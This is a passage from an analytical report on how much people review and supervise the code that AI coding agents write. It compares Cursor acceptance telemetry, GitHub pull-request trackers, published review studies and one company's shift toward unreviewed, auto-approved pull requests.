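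Many developers prefer to review changes outside Cursor. leoing (2025) asked for an option to keep all changes automatically, writing that he never reviews in Cursor and always does so in Git, the version-control program that stores a project's commits. Another user replied that he never clicks "Keep All" and just commits, and Cursor then accepts everything. A similar thread, *Feature Request*, argues that committing already explicitly confirms the changes, so the extra click is redundant.

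Reading the code and pressing the button can therefore come apart in either direction:

| What the developer does | Clicks to accept in Cursor | When a person reads the code |
|---|---|---|
| Presses "Keep All" without looking | Yes | Never |
| Reads the diff in Git, then commits | No | Before the commit |
| Lets the agent commit, then reviews the pull request | No | After the commit |
| Lets the agent commit and merges unread | No | Never |

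Only the developer in the last row fits Gergely's description, but a measure based on the button would put three of the four in the automatic group. It would also count the developer in the first row as a manual reviewer. Developers like this one may be common, since few testers noticed the dangerous command in Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts.

The engineer in Cursor's video doesn't share Gergely's reading. He said 36% was lower than he had expected from online discussion, and that many companies require at least one person to approve a pull request before it merges. He conceded that this check might be cursory. But it happens after the automatic step, and a count of accepted changes doesn't include it.

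Cursor also changed the product in ways that could raise the automatic share even if developers' habits stayed the same. In early February 2026, the editor had an option called "Auto-Accept on Commit", though a user complained in *Auto-Accept on Commit does not Work* that he still had to accept each edit by hand. In a later thread, *"Auto Accept on commit" setting removed / cannot be disabled*, a user with a version from February 19 complained that automatic acceptance could not be turned off. Support confirmed that Cursor had removed the setting on purpose and that the editor now accepts all pending changes at every commit. It recommended reading the diff in Git before committing. A developer who followed that advice would check every line, but Cursor could still record the acceptance as automatic.

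Other settings have a similar effect. Turning off the highlighted diffs makes Cursor apply changes with no review buttons, according to an answer in *How to disable auto-keep*. The user who opened the thread wanted the buttons back. Cursor's new agent window also moved the default from accepting individual changes towards reviewing a whole session, according to a reply in *Bring back per-change Apply + inline diff review*. Someone who reads the full diff at the end of a session may understand it better than someone who approved it piece by piece.

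Gergely links the jump to the release of two stronger models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. People could well have stopped clicking because the models were better, but removing a setting would also produce a sudden rise. Cursor could tell these explanations apart by comparing users who updated the editor at different times, since they would all have had access to the new models on the same day.

The Developer Habits Report has other figures that give a better reason for concern about review. The number of lines added per pull request grew to 2.5 times its earlier level in a year, and pull requests with at least a thousand changed lines became more common. If reviewers still spend the same time on each pull request, they spend 60% less time on each added line. Sarkar found no significant growth of this kind, but his study centred on the time when the agent became the default, while the report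 follows Cursor's users into 2026. The engineer in the video cautions that some of the added lines are in generated files that few people read, so reviewers' work may have grown less than the line counts.

The report also found that more of the AI-written lines that developers accept are still in the code an hour later. The code may have become better, or people may not have reviewed it yet, since a colleague may not open the pull request until the next day. A longer window would be more informative, especially if Cursor reported automatically and manually accepted changes separately. If people later rewrote or reverted both kinds equally often, automatic acceptance probably reduced real supervision only a little.

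## Counts of pull requests written by agents on GitHub

An editor's telemetry mostly stops when code leaves the developer's machine. Outsiders can still look for code that reaches public projects on GitHub, and several groups count the pull requests there that coding agents wrote or helped to write. Their results vary widely. Two trackers report rates for Claude Code that differ by a factor of about 1,500, mainly because they recognise agents differently and cover different months. The counts show that agents produce a large amount of public code, but they give very little information about how closely people supervised it.

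### How researchers recognise an agent

GitHub doesn't require anyone to disclose that an agent wrote a pull request, so researchers search for marks that identify the agent. Copilot's cloud agent puts its changes on a branch (a separate copy of the code) whose name starts with "copilot/". When Codex runs on OpenAI's servers, its branch names normally start with "codex/". When a developer uses Claude Code in her terminal, it adds a line to each commit by default that names Claude as co-author, and she may open the pull request herself.

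Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*, listed the marks of several dozen agents and searched GitHub for them on October 20, 2025. For five well-known products, the most common mark of each kind had roughly this many matches:

| Product | Branch name | Commits with the agent as author or co-author | Configuration or instruction files |
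|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | codex/ (2.1 million) | 305 | AGENTS.md, shared with other agents (37,500) |
| Claude Code | claude/ (20,700) | 2.7 million | .claude/ folder (141,000) |
| Copilot | copilot/ (338,000) | 190,000 | copilot-instructions.md (45,300) |
| Cursor | cursor/ (209,000) | 206,000 | .cursor/ folder (98,300) |
| Devin | devin/ (49,800) | 14,800 | – |

Some agents leave other marks. Devin opens pull requests from its own bot account, many Codex pull requests carry a "codex" label, and Replit writes "Generated by Replit" in its commit messages.

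Developers can remove most of these marks, sometimes without meaning to. A setting in Claude Code turns off the co-author line, and Codex users can change the branch prefix. Many projects "squash" a pull request when they merge it, which combines its commits into one and can delete the co-author lines. None of this removes a configuration file, but the file shows only that someone set up an agent, not that the agent wrote any particular change.

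The marks that identify an agent's work also change as products change. Claude Code had no pull-request workflow of its own until September 29, 2025, so PRarena, a site that tracks agents' pull requests, had no data on it. Yet Robbes and colleagues found that more projects used Claude Code than any other agent. AGENTS.md began as Codex's instruction file but became a common standard from August 2025, so finding one no longer identifies the agent.

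### The AIDev dataset

The best-known academic collection, AIDev, contains 932,791 pull requests by five agents, across 116,211 repositories and 72,189 developers (Li, Zhang and Hassan, *AIDev*, 2026). The paper dates from February 2026, but its data end on August 1, 2025, before Claude Code could open pull requests by itself.

Li and colleagues published their search queries with a smaller release of the dataset, in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025). Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, compared the larger release with their own search for commits in World of Code, an archive that covers more than 180 million repositories:

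| Agent | AIDev's search | Search starts | Pull requests in AIDev | Commits in World of Code, to autumn 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Branch starting with codex/ | May 16, 2025 | 814,522 | 843 |
| Copilot | Branch starting with copilot/, plus account name | January 1, 2025 | 50,447 | 1,127,201 |
| Cursor | Branch starting with cursor/ | January 1, 2025 | 32,941 | 0 |
| Devin | Devin's bot account | December 24, 2024 | 29,744 | 215,998 |
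| Claude Code | The text "Co-Authored-By: Claude" | February 24, 2025 | 5,137 | 850,157 |

Codex accounts for 87% of AIDev's pull requests after only eleven weeks of data, but for hardly any of the commits. The reverse is true of Claude Code. Khosravani and Mockus attribute this to how people use the products. Codex delivers its work as pull requests, and squashing the commits then removes the evidence that Codex wrote them. Claude Code signs commits directly, but the text of the pull request often doesn't mention it.

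A study that uses only one of these records can therefore miss most users of an agent. Through July 2025, the commit search found Claude Code in 7,102 repositories, 79% of which were missing from AIDev. The commit search found only 37 of AIDev's 84,704 Codex repositories. Searching only for Claude's bot account would have found 28,154 of the 850,157 commits, or 3.3%.

The kinds of work people appear to delegate also differ between pull requests and commits. For Devin, which appears in both records, new features made up 45% of pull requests but 21% of commits, while bug fixes made up 27% of pull requests and 46% of commits. The two samples come from different repositories, so differences between the projects may explain part of the gap. Still, someone who looked only at the pull requests would probably overestimate how much of Devin's work was new features.

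Most pull requests in AIDev come from projects that few people follow. Only 33,596 of them, or 3.6%, are in repositories with more than 100 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks. In the 2025 release, Codex had about 17 times as many pull requests as Devin overall, but Devin had slightly more in repositories with at least 500 stars (2,729 against 2,686).

Pull requests also vary in how much work they contain. Li and colleagues describe one developer who opened 164 pull requests with an agent in three days, after opening 176 without one in three years. The agent's pull requests may have been much smaller, so this was not necessarily three years' work. Products also differ in when they open a pull request. According to LogicStar's *Agents in the Wild*, a tracker of agent pull requests, Codex creates one only after a person approves, while Copilot opens a draft without approval. If the developer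 at the online shop discards a bad fix, Copilot's count still goes up by one, but Codex's does not.

### How many projects show signs of an agent

Counting projects avoids some of these problems, because one mark of an agent is enough to count a project. In *Agentic Much?*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) searched about 129,000 public projects for agents' files, commits, branches and labels. Each project had at least 10 stars, 100 commits and 5,000 lines of code, and had been active in the previous three months. They estimated that 16% to 23% of the projects had adopted a coding agent by the end of October 2025. When they repeated the search on February 21, 2026, the estimate was 22% to 29%.

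The lower figure in each range is a count. In February, 15,467 projects contained either an agent's files or a Git ignore rule for such files. Another 12,951 had neither, but did have commits by agents. Together, these were 22.2% of 128,018 projects.

The higher figure adds an estimate of hidden use. Only 61% of the projects with signs of agent files also had visible agent commits. Robbes and colleagues assumed that ag请 commits were equally hard to detect in projects without such files. The 12,951 projects found through commits would then be 61% of a true total of about 21,220, which raises estimated overall adoption to 28.7%.

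The higher estimate assumes that every project with an agent's file uses the agent. If a developer adds a CLAUDE.md file and gives up on Claude Code the next day, the project is counted as hidden use, which raises the estimate. Other studies found visible agent commits in similar proportions of projects. *A Dataset of Agentic AI Coding Tool Configurations* (2026) found commits co-authored by an AI in 3,392 of 4,738 projects with such files (72%), and Khosravani and Mockus found Claude commits in 64% of projects with Claude's files. None of these figures shows whether the remaining projects hid their agent or had stopped using it.

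Robbes and colleagues drew up their list of projects in August 2025 and searched the same list again later, so an influx of new projects can't explain the rise, as it could in most usage data. But the count is mostly cumulative, so a project with one agent commit in 2025 still counts in 2026 even if nobody has used an agent there since. The researchers also kept adding to the marks of agent use they searched for, which may account for some of the rise. The rise shows that more projects had tried an agent at some point, but not that their developers were delegating more each month.

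For a follow-up, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects*, searched 12,794 projects created after that August and ran the older list again in early April 2026:

| | Older projects | Newer projects |
|---|---|---|
| Lower estimate of adoption | 26.5% | 71.8% |
| Higher estimate of adoption | 32.9% | 76.2% |
| Projects with agent files where over 20% of commits were AI-assisted | 21.1% | 41.2% |

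Adoption was more than twice as high in the newer projects, but some of that gap comes from how projects qualified. A new project had at most about seven months to reach 100 commits, 5,000 lines and 10 stars. An agent makes it much easier to reach the commit and line thresholds, so projects that use one are more likely to qualify. Many of the new projects are also tools for coding agents, whose developers would almost certainly use agents themselves. The comparison therefore shows how people build a certain kind of new project, not whether the same developers are delegating more of their work.

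### What the live trackers count

Several websites keep running totals of agents' pull requests. LogicStar sorts every pull request in its database into human, bot or one of ten agents. *The State of Coding AI on GitHub* (Tianzhou, 2026) counts only pull requests opened by bot accounts, and Tianzhou warns that this misses agent work submitted from people's own accounts. Amplifying, which runs an index of coding agents, searches GitHub for each agent's marks. Its *Agent Trends* (2026) gives daily averages up to October 31 on the main site, and an August copy gives lower averages for Claude Code and Codex.

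| Tracker | Method | Dates | Claude Code | Codex | Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogicStar | Rules applied to each pull request | May 15, 2025 to May 2026 | 17,009 in total | 2,079,554 in total | 320,077 in total |
| Tianzhou | Bot accounts only | February 9 to March 10, 2026 | – | – | 88,943 in total |
| Amplifying, August copy | Search for marks | May 11 to August 26, 2026 | 71,034 per weekday | 23,142 per weekday | 3,017 per weekday |
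| Amplifying, main site | Search for marks | May 11 to October 31, 2026 | 93,703 per weekday | 28,566 per weekday | 2,687 per weekday |

Both Amplifying averages start on May 11, so the later one includes the earlier period. If the older data did not change between the two copies, Claude Code must have averaged about 131,000 pull requests per weekday from August 27 to October 31 to raise the overall average to its later level.

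The most striking disagreement is over Claude Code pull requests. LogicStar counted 17,009 in about a year, or roughly 330 a week. Amplifying's August average was 71,034 per weekday, which comes to about 480,000 a week with weekends included, nearly 1,500 times LogicStar's rate.

Timing explains much of this difference, because LogicStar's copy ends in the month Amplifying's averages begin, and Claude Code was growing fast. But Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) also gives earlier Claude Code figures of 7,700 pull requests a week in September 2025 and 18,800 a week in December. One week in December therefore exceeded LogicStar's total for the entire year. Different dates can't explain that, so the trackers must be finding different pull requests.

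Amplifying's earlier figures allow a rough split of the gap. Comparing them with LogicStar's average shows the effect of detection, and comparing them with the summer of 2026 shows the effect of time:

| Amplifying's figure used as the link | Effect of different detection | Effect of later dates |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025, 7,700 a week | 24-fold | 63-fold |
| December 2025, 18,800 a week | 57-fold | 26-fold |

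In either row, the two effects multiply to roughly 1,500. The split assumes that LogicStar found Claude Code's pull requests at a steady rate through the year and that all of Amplifying's growth was real. Both assumptions are uncertain, but each effect seems to be at least a factor of 20.

LogicStar's rule for identifying Claude Code pull requests is probably narrow, since Robbes and colleagues' search in October 2025 had already found about 20,700 matches for the claude/ branch name alone. LogicStar's database may also be incomplete, because it had 320,077 Copilot pull requests by May 2026, fewer than the 338,000 matches for copilot/ in the October search.

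Amplifying's numbers are imprecise and inconsistent. Its *Methodology* describes the counts for Copilot, Jules and Devin as exact, but those for Claude Code, Cursor and Codex as estimates, the largest of which can vary by 30% to 40% between measurements. Amplifying's own pages differ by more than that. The October averages imply more than 16 million Claude Code pull requests since May 11, but the November edition of its market report gives 4.2 million for all time. The averages for Devin add up to about 228,000 since May, more than the all-time total of 161,000, although its counts are supposed to be exact.

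Its commit figures are also unsteady. Amplifying lists 11.5 million Claude Code commits for the week that ended on October 25, while the November edition lists 3 million for the week after. The estimate of pull requests was 1.6 million for both weeks. Developers are unlikely to have cut their commits by three quarters in a week while opening just as many pull requests.

Amplifying calls all its counts minimums because so much agent work leaves no visible trace. But the estimate of 71,034 a day is imprecise enough that it could also be too high, so it isn't a safe minimum. The total of 4.2 million is a more cautious estimate, though Amplifying calls it the softest in its table because it relies on matching text in pull requests. It is still nearly 250 times LogicStar's figure, though it covers about six more months. LogicStar almost certainly misses most of Claude Code's visible work, but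 Amplifying's data isn't enough to determine how much of that work there is.

### Agents' share of all pull requests

The ten agents that LogicStar tracks opened about 2.9 million of the 37.5 million pull requests in its database, or 7.7%. Ordinary bots, such as those that update a project's dependencies, opened another 13.7 million. The agents' share of the remaining pull requests was 12.2%. The true share was probably higher, because LogicStar must have misclassified many agent pull requests as human.

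Amplifying instead classifies the most recent public pull requests at a given moment. In its November 2026 edition, 21% of the 1,805 pull requests sampled carried an agent's mark, and 19.4% carried Claude Code's. Dependency bots accounted for another 8.4%, and excluding them raises the agents' share to about 23%.

| Source | Period | Agents' share of all pull requests | Share without bots |
|---|---|---|---|
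| LogicStar | May 2025 to May 2026 | 7.7% | 12.2% |
| Amplifying | Late October 2026 | 21% | 23%* |

\* Leaves out dependency bots only.

The two sources recognise Claude Code too differently for these shares to show that agents' part in public development tripled. Amplifying's samples also vary a great deal. The share was 21% of 600 pull requests in its August edition, 32.5% in another copy of its trends page with samples up to September 27, and 17.8% of 1,990 in its December edition. In a random sample of about 1,800, chance would usually move the share by no more than two points.

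The likely reason is that each sample covers a very short time. Amplifying takes up to 1,000 pull requests at once. If Claude Code's 1.6 million a week were 19.4% of all public pull requests, the total would be about 8.2 million a week, or 1,000 every 74 seconds. One script that opens many pull requests, or the time of day in California, could change a sample's result considerably.

The samples also fit poorly with the weekly estimates. Between late August and late October, Amplifying's estimate for Claude Code tripled from 514,000 to 1.6 million pull requests a week, and the total for its six main agents grew about two and a half times. The agents' share of the samples was 21% at both times. Both results can be right only if all other public pull requests also grew about two and a half times in those two months. In a separate Amplifying count, by programming language, the agents' share for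 October was 30.1%.

Khosravani and Mockus found that the share of commits with an agent's mark, excluding ordinary bots, rose from 1.6% in December 2025 to 6.7% in March 2026. Their search did not cover Cursor, so Cursor's new marks in 2026 can't explain the rise. The share is much lower than the shares for pull requests, but commits and pull requests are different units, and the World of Code archive misses many recent commits.

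GitHub could settle what share of pull requests agents write, but it does not seem to have published an official figure by late 2026. Its *Octoverse* (2025) reports 518.7 million merged pull requests in a year but does not count agents' pull requests separately. Claw Times (2026) quotes GitHub's chief operating officer, Kyle Daigle, as saying that total commits had reached 275 million a week. It also repeats, from another website, a report by The Information that agents opened more than 17 million pull requests in March 2026, up from about 4 million the previous September. That figure is weak evidence because it comes through two other outlets and without a definition of an agent pull request.

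### When only the label changes

A product can appear to grow because its work becomes easier to identify, as happened with Cursor. According to Amplifying, most work developers did in Cursor's editor reached GitHub under their own names until 2026. Cursor signed almost no commits before February. It then signed about a million a month through the spring in one format, and later 250,000 to 350,000 a week in another.

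The earlier count was not quite zero, since Robbes and colleagues had found about 40,700 commits with the address of Cursor's agent by October 2025. But a chart of signed commits would show an enormous jump in early 2026. Cursor's agent already had twice as many users as its autocomplete feature by that February, so the agent must have been doing much of this work before its commits were labeled.

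An invented team shows the effect. It makes 1,000 commits a month, and an agent writes 400 of them throughout. The agent starts signing its commits in February:

| | January | March |
|---|---|---|
| Commits the agent wrote | 400 | 400 |
| Commits with the agent's mark | 0 | 400 |
| Commits that look human | 1,000 | 600 |
| Apparent agent share | 0% | 40% |

Nobody on the team changed anything, but someone who saw only the marks would wrongly conclude that the agent had taken over 40% of the work in two months and that people had started to write far less code.

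To check for this, researchers could follow the accounts that now have signed Cursor commits back to the months before February. If their unsigned commits fell by about as many as their signed commits rose, the growth came from the label. If they held steady, the agent probably added new work. Researchers could also use a mark that didn't change, such as the cursor/ branch name, though it covers only agents that run in the background.

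Counts are too low when an agent's pull requests lose the mark that identifies them. Amplifying had to retire its method of finding Codex pull requests in November 2025, and Codex briefly seemed to vanish from its data until Amplifying found another method. Amplifying still can't count the work Codex does on developers' own machines, because that work leaves no mark it can use. If developers moved from the cloud version to the local one, Codex use would appear to fall even if it had risen.

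### What the marks leave out

The marks are fairly reliable. Robbes and colleagues checked about 400 marked commits and 400 marked pull requests by hand and found clear false positives in 2% of the commits and 0.25% of the pull requests, along with some borderline cases. A careful count of marked pull requests is therefore a reasonable lower limit on how many involved an agent. But counting all the code in those pull requests as the agent's could overstate how much it wrote, since a developer may have rewritten most of the code in some of them.

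Public counts can mislead because they leave out private repositories, where companies do much of their work. Copilot's weekly pull requests on public GitHub fell from about 45,000 in December 2025 to 12,025 in late October 2026, according to Amplifying, while Copilot had 4.7 million paying users. Use of the agent may have fallen in public projects, but companies could have been using it more over the same period.

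The largest gap in the data on human involvement is supervision. Robbes and colleagues point out that commits usually show only the end result, not the original request or how closely anyone followed the agent.

Public repositories hold a few better clues to how much developers delegate and supervise. When a developer assigns an agent to a GitHub issue (a bug report or feature request), the issue's text serves as the request, so researchers can see how much the developer specified. Some projects also publish their agent's settings, including which actions need a person's approval. Robbes and colleagues suggest comparing projects that let agents act freely with projects that supervise them more closely. Such a study would still miss developers' private settings, but it could test whether projects with looser permissions later have to undo more of the agent's work.

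## How people steer and review agent pull requests

A pull request's history on GitHub can show who commented on the agent's code, who changed it and who merged it. Raida and Hou (2026), in *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects*, used these histories to sort 25,264 agent pull requests from 2,361 projects. They concluded that a single developer both reviewed and modified the agent's work in 78.9% of them. However, other researchers who studied largely the same pull requests found no recorded review for most of them, so the 78.9% figure may not indicate close supervision.

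### One reviewer, or none on record

Raida and Hou sampled pull requests from the part of the AIDev dataset that covers projects with at least 100 stars. Codex, Copilot or Claude Code wrote them between May and July 2025, and all the pull requests had since been merged or closed.

| People who took part | Share of pull requests |
|---|---|
| One person, who reviewed and also committed code | 78.9% |
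| One person, who reviewed but committed nothing | 9.8% |
| Two or more people | 11.3% |

The count behind the first row, 19,488, is only 77.1% of 25,264, perhaps because Raida and Hou left out some rare combinations of people. More importantly, no row covers pull requests that nobody reviewed. Raida and Hou identify participants partly from merge and close events, so someone who only pressed the merge button may count as the reviewer.

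The commits are also ambiguous. Raida and Hou treat a commit as human unless its author, committer or message names an agent or a bot. But *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild* (Popescu, Gros and colleagues, 2026) reports that Codex often records its commits under the developer's account. Suppose the developer at the online shop has Codex fix the double discount and merges the result without reading it. If the commit is recorded under her account, she could appear in the first row as someone who both reviewed and modified the agent's work.

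A manual check suggests that this is common. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 364 merged agent pull requests and found that 79.1% had merged with no visible exchange of feedback and no commits by a reviewer. Human involvement was visible in 29 of 49 Copilot pull requests but in only 1 of 167 from Codex. The 79.1% is almost the same as Raida and Hou's 78.9% but means nearly the opposite. Raida and Hou's figure is therefore best read as the share of pull requests in which only one person appears, whether or not that person corrected anything.

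*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) reports that 54.9% of 475 merged Claude Code pull requests needed no revision, compared with 58.5% of human ones. Bug fixes were the most common kind of revision, at 47.7%, so the time between opening and merging was often spent correcting real faults. Raida and Hou don't report how many pull requests merged unchanged.

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, looked for recorded reviews in all 33,596 agent pull requests from the same part of AIDev:

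| Recorded review | Share of agent pull requests |
|---|---|
| None | 61.4% |
| By AI agents only | 22.7% |
| With at least one person | 15.9% |

Duma and colleagues count a pull request as unreviewed if it has no comments, even if someone approved it silently. But few of the 61.4% they count as unreviewed could have been silently approved by a second person. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) found that only 39.7% of the same pull requests received a review or comment of any kind from an account other than the author's.

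But the account that opens a pull request often belongs to the person who would review it. Codex, Cursor and Claude Code open pull requests through the account of the developer who started them, while Copilot and Devin use bot accounts. A developer who carefully reads Codex's fix before merging it therefore appears on GitHub as an author merging her own pull request, whereas if she read Copilot's fix just as carefully and commented on it, she would appear as a reviewer of a bot's work.

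The 15.9% rate of human review is low partly because many agent pull requests come from projects where recorded review is rare. Duma and colleagues compared agent and human pull requests in projects that had both, and found that 30.1% of the agent ones and 30.8% of the human ones had a person's review. Subtracting those projects from the totals leaves about 24,000 agent pull requests, of which only 10% had a person's review. The 15.9% therefore doesn't show that people review agents' pull requests less than each other's.

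The comparison does not adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes, and *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Khelifi et al., 2026) reached a different result. It found that in AIDev projects with both agent and human pull requests, people intervened in a smaller share of the agent ones. Most of the interventions on agent pull requests were guidance, such as explaining the project's context or enforcing its conventions.

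In the shared projects, 25.9% of human comments on agent pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a failing test, compared with 1.6% on human pull requests. A developer can give an instruction like that after looking only at the test result. Duma and colleagues put "thanks" and "LGTM" ("looks good to me") in the same category as detailed remarks on the design, so the other comments aren't all careful criticism either.

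### Small teams and low-risk changes

Many projects may have nobody else to review a pull request. Projects with one to five contributors made up 15% of Raida and Hou's sample but averaged 50.2 agent pull requests each, compared with 5.6 for those with medium-sized teams and 6.7 for those with large ones. These averages imply about 30,000 pull requests, more than the sample contains, so at least one average must be too high. Small teams still seem to have produced around half of the total or more. A few very active projects account for much of this, since the median project had only one or two agent pull requests in three months.

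More agent work did not bring in more reviewers. In Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents*, Raida says that even in small teams with more than 30 agent pull requests, most of those pull requests still had a single reviewer. The merge rate was 81.2% with one person involved and 80.3% with several. These rates are weak evidence about the value of a second reviewer because the work differed, with features the most common type when one person was involved and fixes the most common when several were. A second reviewer can also improve a change that would have merged anyway.

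Projects may skip review of agents' pull requests mainly where they expect little harm. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that projects that merge some pull requests without review skipped it for 69% of agents' changes to tests, 41% of their refactorings (reorganising code without changing what it does) and 25% of their bug fixes. For human pull requests, the rate was between 8% and 14% for every type of change. Skipping review of tests is questionable, though, because if an agent writes a test that checks only SAVE10 and never save10, the test will pass while the discount bug remains.

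The same study found that the share of agent pull requests that received no review fell steadily from about May 2025. If developers were simply paying less attention as they got used to agents, the share should have risen. But automated reviewers may have contributed to the fall, and developers had also begun using agents in different kinds of projects.

### What a merge rate measures

People often treat the share of an agent's pull requests that merge as a score for quality or trust. The score depends heavily on the denominator. LogicStar divides merged pull requests by closed ones, because an open one may still be under review or forgotten. Popescu and colleagues divide by all pull requests, since one that stays open may have cost developers effort without solving their problem. LogicStar's counts allow both calculations:

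| Author | Merged, out of closed | Merged, out of opened | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 93.4% | 86.6% | 7.3% |
| Claude Code | 87.3% | 78.0% | 10.7% |
| Cursor | 83.7% | 55.0% | 34.4% |
| Human | 80.3% | 71.6% | 10.9% |
| Copilot | 77.4% | 62.5% | 19.3% |
| Devin | 74.1% | 62.0% | 16.4% |

Cursor's agent has a higher merge rate than people when the rate is calculated over closed pull requests, but the lowest in the table when it is calculated over all opened ones, because over a third of its pull requests were still open. The first rate leaves out work that people abandoned without closing it, and the second counts new pull requests that are still open as failures. Following each pull request for a fixed period, such as 30 days, would avoid both problems.

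No choice of which pull requests to count can make the merge rates of Codex and Copilot comparable, because Codex waits for a person's approval before opening a pull request and Copilot does not. Suppose developers give each agent 100 tasks and use 70 of the results from each. Codex users discard 25 of the bad results before opening a pull request, so 70 of 75 merge, or 93%. Copilot opens a pull request for all 100, so its rate is 70%, even though the agents did equally well and the developers were equally strict.

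Commit counts fit this explanation. In data Popescu and colleagues collected from June to August 2025, Codex pull requests had about 1.3 commits each and Copilot's had about 3.8. Even without Copilot's first commit, which is often a placeholder, its pull requests had about twice as many commits as Codex's. More of the revision therefore seems to happen inside the pull request with Copilot, while Codex users can ask for changes in the chat before a pull request exists.

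The median merged Codex pull request took half a minute from opening to merging. That is too short to read most changes, so the developer either checked the code beforehand or didn't check it. Popescu and colleagues suggest that developers may have reviewed the code earlier or that the tasks may have been simpler. Codex requires the developer's approval, but a developer can approve code without reading it. The difference in design could account for the whole gap between Codex and Copilot, but nobody has measured its effect.

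The kind of project also affects how often pull requests are merged. About 75% of the Codex pull requests that Popescu and colleagues sampled were in projects with no stars, compared with 60% of Copilot's and 41% of those by people. In a personal project, the developer who merges a pull request is often the one who asked for it, and she has little reason to open it unless she already plans to keep the code. In a popular project, merging usually means that a maintainer has accepted an outsider's work.

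### Longer conversations with Cursor's cloud agents

Developers can also steer a cloud agent by sending it further messages. Cursor published figures for June 2026 that relate the length of a conversation to what came out of it:

| Conversation length | Opened a pull request | Of those, merged | Merged, out of all conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One turn | About a third | 67% | About 22% |
| 12 or more turns | Over 80% | 59% | At least 47% |

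The last column is the product of the other two. Long conversations were at least twice as likely as one-turn conversations to end in merged code, even though their pull requests were merged somewhat less often. Cursor's heading, "A few more turns go a long way", suggests that the extra messages caused the increase.

One-turn conversations produced 33 pull requests per 100, but some of these conversations probably never called for one. A developer might ask the cloud agent why the discount applies twice, read the answer and stop. If 55 of every 100 were questions like this, the 33 pull requests would have come from the other 45, a rate of 73%, which is close to the rate for the longest conversations.

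The developer also decides whether to continue after seeing the first result. She may give up after one turn and write the fix herself if the agent has badly misunderstood the task, but she has good reason to send a correction if the result is nearly right. Long conversations would then tend to involve tasks that were already going well, and would lead to more merged code even if the corrections achieved little.

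Opening a pull request can also make the conversation longer, because a colleague may ask for changes, and each request the developer passes on to the agent adds a turn. The lower merge rate could come from harder tasks, which need more messages and still fail more often, rather than from steering.

Cursor could get closer to an answer by taking conversations with the same kind of task and a similar first result, and comparing those the developer continued with those the developer did not. The existing figures show that people often stay involved after handing a task to a remote agent, at least when they want the code to merge. The figures cover a single month, so they don't show whether this has become more or less common.

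### Review at a company that doubled its output

The GitHub studies mostly cover the summer of 2025, and they can't follow the same developers as those developers delegate more work to agents. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) does this at one software company, with records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year using AI. The company paid for Cursor and Claude Code without usage limits.

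Pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after the developer adopted the tools, and in their main estimate they attribute a 1.46-fold increase to AI use. The size of that effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them.

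Total pull requests grew 3.1-fold, because the company also had more active developers, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to handle, and the median pull request had also grown from 35 changed lines to 61. The company's review practices changed a great deal:

| Share of pull requests | Before | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
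| Reviewed with a written comment from a person | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

By the end of the period, about a third of pull requests had no human review, up from about a ninth. Late in the period, the company began sending some through AI review and automatic approval. This increase is much stronger evidence of declining supervision than the missing reviews on public GitHub, because the data cover the same organisation over time and count approvals without comments as reviews. The data still don't capture developers who read their own agent's code before asking for approval.

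The shares alone would suggest that people were doing less reviewing. The growth in volume changes the picture. If the shares and the volume start from the same baseline, every 100 earlier pull requests correspond to 310 later ones:

| | Out of 100 before | Out of 310 later | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| With any human review | 89 | 211 | 2.4-fold |
| With a written comment from a person | 39 | 65 | 1.7-fold |
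| With no human review | 11 | 99 | 9-fold |

People reviewed more than twice as many pull requests as before, while the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. Written reviews grew only slightly faster than the number of reviewers. He and colleagues also found that the median reviewer wrote comments on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed capacity for detailed review and handled most of the extra work with quick approvals.

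Reviewers' limited time is a more likely explanation for silent approvals than better code. If the code has improved, a careful reviewer may read all of it and approve it without comment. But for better code to explain the pattern, the need for comments would have had to fall by just enough to keep each reviewer's number of written reviews flat, which would be a remarkable coincidence.

Among pull requests by the same author in the same month, and after adjusting for size, AI-written ones also took about 20% longer from the first human review to the merge and drew about 9% more human comments. They did not go through more rounds of revision. However, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) describes a study by Zhong and colleagues that found 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code in 278,790 review conversations. Neither result measures how long people spent reading, because most of a long review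 can be time in a queue.

Detailed review stayed slow even after the company's overall merge times recovered. Among pull requests with written human comments, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge before the surge, 114 hours at the peak and about 73 hours in 2026. Overall times improved mainly because fewer pull requests went through detailed review.

The share of pull requests that merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat, and the share that undid earlier changes declined slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written pull request with a bug fix than with a new feature. The company's data therefore show no sudden fall in quality. But the merge rate is weak evidence of quality once automatic approval helps decide what merges, and developers can undo a faulty change only after somebody notices the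 fault, which may happen less often if fewer people read the code.

He and colleagues call the company an unusually favourable case, so few others have probably increased their output this much. Its reviewers may also have been under more pressure than most, because the target rewarded merged pull requests rather than careful reading. Other companies could expand their review teams along with their output, or ask developers to open fewer pull requests.

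### How long the code lasts

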